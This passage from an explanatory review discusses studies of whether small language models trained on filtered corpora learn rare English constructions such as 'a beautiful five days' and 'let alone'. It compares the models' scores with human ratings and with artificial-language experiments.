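PMI(m, n) = log [ p(m, n) / (p(m) × p(n)) ]

which is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and higher if they occur together more often. They calculated it separately for each type of modifier. Adjectives averaged 3.24, numerals 2.59 and demonstratives 0.82, so a learner who put the more strongly associated word next to the noun would usually produce the English order. But when the researchers applied this rule to each test phrase, it agreed with the models' choices only 52% to 54% of the time. Associations between particular words therefore don't explain the preference, though the positions of whole classes of words still might.

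Some direct evidence for the models' strongest preference may also have survived the filter. In "Those two were very fast", the numeral takes the place of the noun, so the filter would not have removed it. The researchers searched for such phrases and found none, which is surprising for an ordinary English phrase in 100 million tokens of text. The search or the parser may have missed some.

### Ratings of "a beautiful five days"

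Minimal pairs record which sentence a model prefers, whereas ratings also show how good or bad people find each one. *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments*, the source of the ratings for "a beautiful five days", collected one rating for each of 3,420 sentences, with 190 people rating 18 sentences each. A single rating is unreliable, but averages over many similar sentences are more informative.

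Kyle Mahowald, who ran the study, sorted the sentences by type of adjective and noun. People accepted every type of adjective tested with nouns for time, distance or units, as in "five days" or "five pages". When the noun was for objects or works of art, they rated phrases with words like "beautiful" significantly lower than phrases with words about quantity, like "mere" and "hefty". They gave the lowest ratings to adjectives of colour, size and shape, which Mahowald tested only with nouns for people and objects. This fits the idea that the adjective has to describe the group as a whole.

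Misra and Mahowald compared these ratings with their own models' SLOR scores, which correct for length and word frequency. They put both on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Across types of adjective and noun, scores from models trained on the full corpus followed much the same pattern as people's ratings, and so did scores from models trained without any of the examples the researchers had found. With nouns for people, for instance, both sets of models scored phrases with adjectives like "hefty" or "beautiful" above phrases with adjectives like "large".

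So the models learned which adjectives suit the construction without seeing examples of it. This result goes further than the accuracy scores, which showed only that models prefer the right arrangement of words. It also makes a crude template that accepts any adjective a less likely explanation.

The agreement doesn't show that models give "a blue five pencils" a low score for the same reason people reject it. The researchers' search looked for plural nouns, so it would have left phrases like "a mere five percent" in the training data. "Mere" and "hefty" often come before numbers in such phrases, while "blue" rarely comes before a number. SLOR does not correct for the frequency of word pairs, so this difference alone could lower the score of "a blue five pencils". It is a weaker explanation for why "beautiful" scores higher than "blue", because "beautiful" rarely comes before a number either.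 That comparison is therefore better evidence that models had learned something about which adjectives can describe a group.

The comparison also used averages for each type, and Misra and Mahowald report no correlation between scores and ratings for individual sentences. Averages can agree even when the scores and ratings order the sentences within a type quite differently. Similarly, the models trained on passives ranked verbs much as people did but did not match people's judgments of each sentence.

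Another of Mahowald's experiments shows that a model can prefer the right sentences but differ from people in how strongly it prefers them. It compared the judgments of GPT-3, which was trained on unfiltered text, with 378 ratings from 126 people. Both rated "a beautiful five days" about as highly as "five beautiful days", and rated four corrupted versions lower. People found the four about equally bad, but GPT-3 rated the versions with swapped words or no article significantly better than those with a singular noun or no adjective, a difference that a minimal-pair test would have missed.

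People's judgments can also differ from what linguists expect. Linguists had claimed that "a beautiful mere five days" is better than "a mere beautiful five days". GPT-3 preferred the second, which would be an error by that standard, but 99 people showed no clear preference. Claims about whether a model matches people are therefore safest when researchers have tested people on the same sentences.

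### "Let alone": form without meaning

In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Wesley Scivetti and colleagues tested form and meaning in the same models. "Let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times in the BabyLM corpus. It joins two phrases much as "and" does, but with more restrictions, and the researchers tested three of them:

- It can't join two full sentences, as in "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone I couldn't lift the red crate".
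- It can't appear inside a cleft, as in "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift".
- It normally needs a negative, so "I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" is ungrammatical.

A model may dislike such sentences simply because they are long or unusual. The researchers therefore made the same change to a sentence with "and", and measured how much each change lowered the SLOR score:

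drop = SLOR(original sentence) − SLOR(changed sentence)

A model passes if the drop with "let alone" is at least as large as the drop with "and", both before and after the two colours are swapped. The researchers therefore put chance at ½ × ½, or 25%. Two further tests made changes that "let alone" allows, so a model that knows the construction should score near 25% on them.

To test meaning, the researchers used a second sentence. "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier, so they compared the scores of "The red crate is heavier than the blue crate" and the reverse, again using "and" as a control. They chose comparisons of weight, height, distance and price so that the test would not depend on knowledge such as whether squid is a stranger food than shrimp.

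Two models were trained on each version of the corpus. The first filter removed "let alone", "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention". The second also removed about 70,000 sentences with "more than" or "less than". The last instead removed every sentence with "let" or "alone". The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Test | Full corpus | No "let alone" or similar phrases | Also no "more than", "less than" | No "let" or "alone" at all |
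|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining full sentences | 88.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
| Cleft | 96.5 | 93.7 | 88.9 | 7.7 |
| Missing negative | 98.6 | 91.9 | 84.9 | 62.9 |
| Allowed: "… let alone lift the red crate" | 31.1 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 25.9 |
| Allowed: "… let alone you the red crate" | 37.5 | 58.1 | 42.4 | 0.1 |
| Meaning | 4.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

Models trained without "let alone" and its relatives still scored above 90% on all three measures of form. Their scores on full sentences and clefts collapsed only when they had never trained on "let" or "alone" in any context. Scivetti and colleagues infer that learning about the two words elsewhere helps the models with the combination.

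Two results in the table weaken the case that the filtered models had learned these restrictions. Models that had never trained on "let" or "alone" still passed 63% of the pairs with a missing negative, so much of the success on that test needs no knowledge of "let alone". The researchers suspect this is because "and" is slightly less natural after a negative, where English often uses "or". The score for "let alone you the red crate" also rose from 38% to 58% when the first filter removed the examples, although this pattern is grammatical and its score should have stayed low. The filtered models may partly have learned that "let alone" goes badly with unusual structures in general, which would raise the score for this pattern as well as for the ungrammatical ones.

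No version of the model did better than chance on meaning. The full-corpus models scored 4.9%, well below the 25% expected by chance, but a model can score this low without having learned the opposite meaning. If an irrelevant feature such as colour decides the comparison, the model passes with the colours in one order, fails with them in the other, and gets no credit. The models also gave the two follow-up sentences nearly equal scores, so they hardly favoured either.

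GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model, chose the right follow-up sentence 94% of the time when asked directly, so the items are solvable, though GPT-4.1 was trained on far more text and given an easier form of the question. The small models may have failed because they could not connect any sentence about lifting crates with one about their weights. A control that states the comparison explicitly, such as "The red crate weighs more than the blue crate", would show whether "let alone" caused the difficulty.

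Scivetti and colleagues say that human learners don't have this gap between form and meaning. This is plausible for adults who use the phrase, and construction grammar predicts that people learn a phrase's form and meaning together. But the study did not test any people, so it shows only that these models learned form before meaning, not how many examples a person needs to learn either.

### Which comparisons match

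None of these studies kept the same structure from people and models and then gave both the same test.

| Structure | Kept from people | Kept from models | How researchers compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modifiers with one noun | examples in the new language, but not in their own | nearly all examples | similar tasks, but with modifiers after the noun for people and before it for models |
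| "A beautiful five days" | nothing | nearly all examples | people's ratings and models' scores for the same sentences |
| Passives | nothing | most passives of chosen verbs | people's ratings set beside scores from full-corpus models |
| Yes/no questions and reflexives | nothing | sentences that reveal the rule | children's results from earlier studies with different tasks |
| "Let alone" | no people tested | all examples, in some models | models set beside linguists' descriptions |

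The ordering of modifiers is the only case in which researchers withheld the same kind of phrase from both models and people, but the human participants had used phrases like "these two green cars" all their lives. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that English speakers could have worked out from English which words belong together and applied this to the new language. In that case, their preference would not necessarily show what people bring to learning a first language.

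Several experiments have tried to reduce this influence. *Silent gesture and noun phrase universals* (Schouwstra, Kirby and Culbertson, 2017) reports two experiments in which English speakers described pictures using only their hands. The 20 participants in the first nearly always used nested orders, and always gestured the adjective after the noun, unlike in English. However, the pictures showed striped or spotted shapes on a screen, so participants may have worked inwards from the screen to the stripes. In the second, which used large and small objects, 20 participants still used nested orders more often than chance, but when the adjective and numeral both followed the noun, they showed no reliable preference for which came first.

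Speakers of Kîîtharaka, a Bantu language, provide more persuasive evidence. Kîîtharaka puts demonstratives closer to the noun than it puts adjectives, so its usual order is not nested. As Tal and colleagues recount, these speakers still preferred nested orders in an artificial language. They can't have copied this preference from their own language's usual order, but they were adults with long experience of how words combine.

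Children have less of that experience, and they may also learn differently. Tal and colleagues point to evidence that children store longer stretches of language as single chunks, which could make them less sensitive to the structure inside a phrase. The children in their study preferred nested orders for two of the three combinations, but they were five or six years old and they too had years of experience with English. The researchers plan to test infants next. Unlike all of these participants, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's models were trained on almost no examples of two kinds of modifier together in any language.
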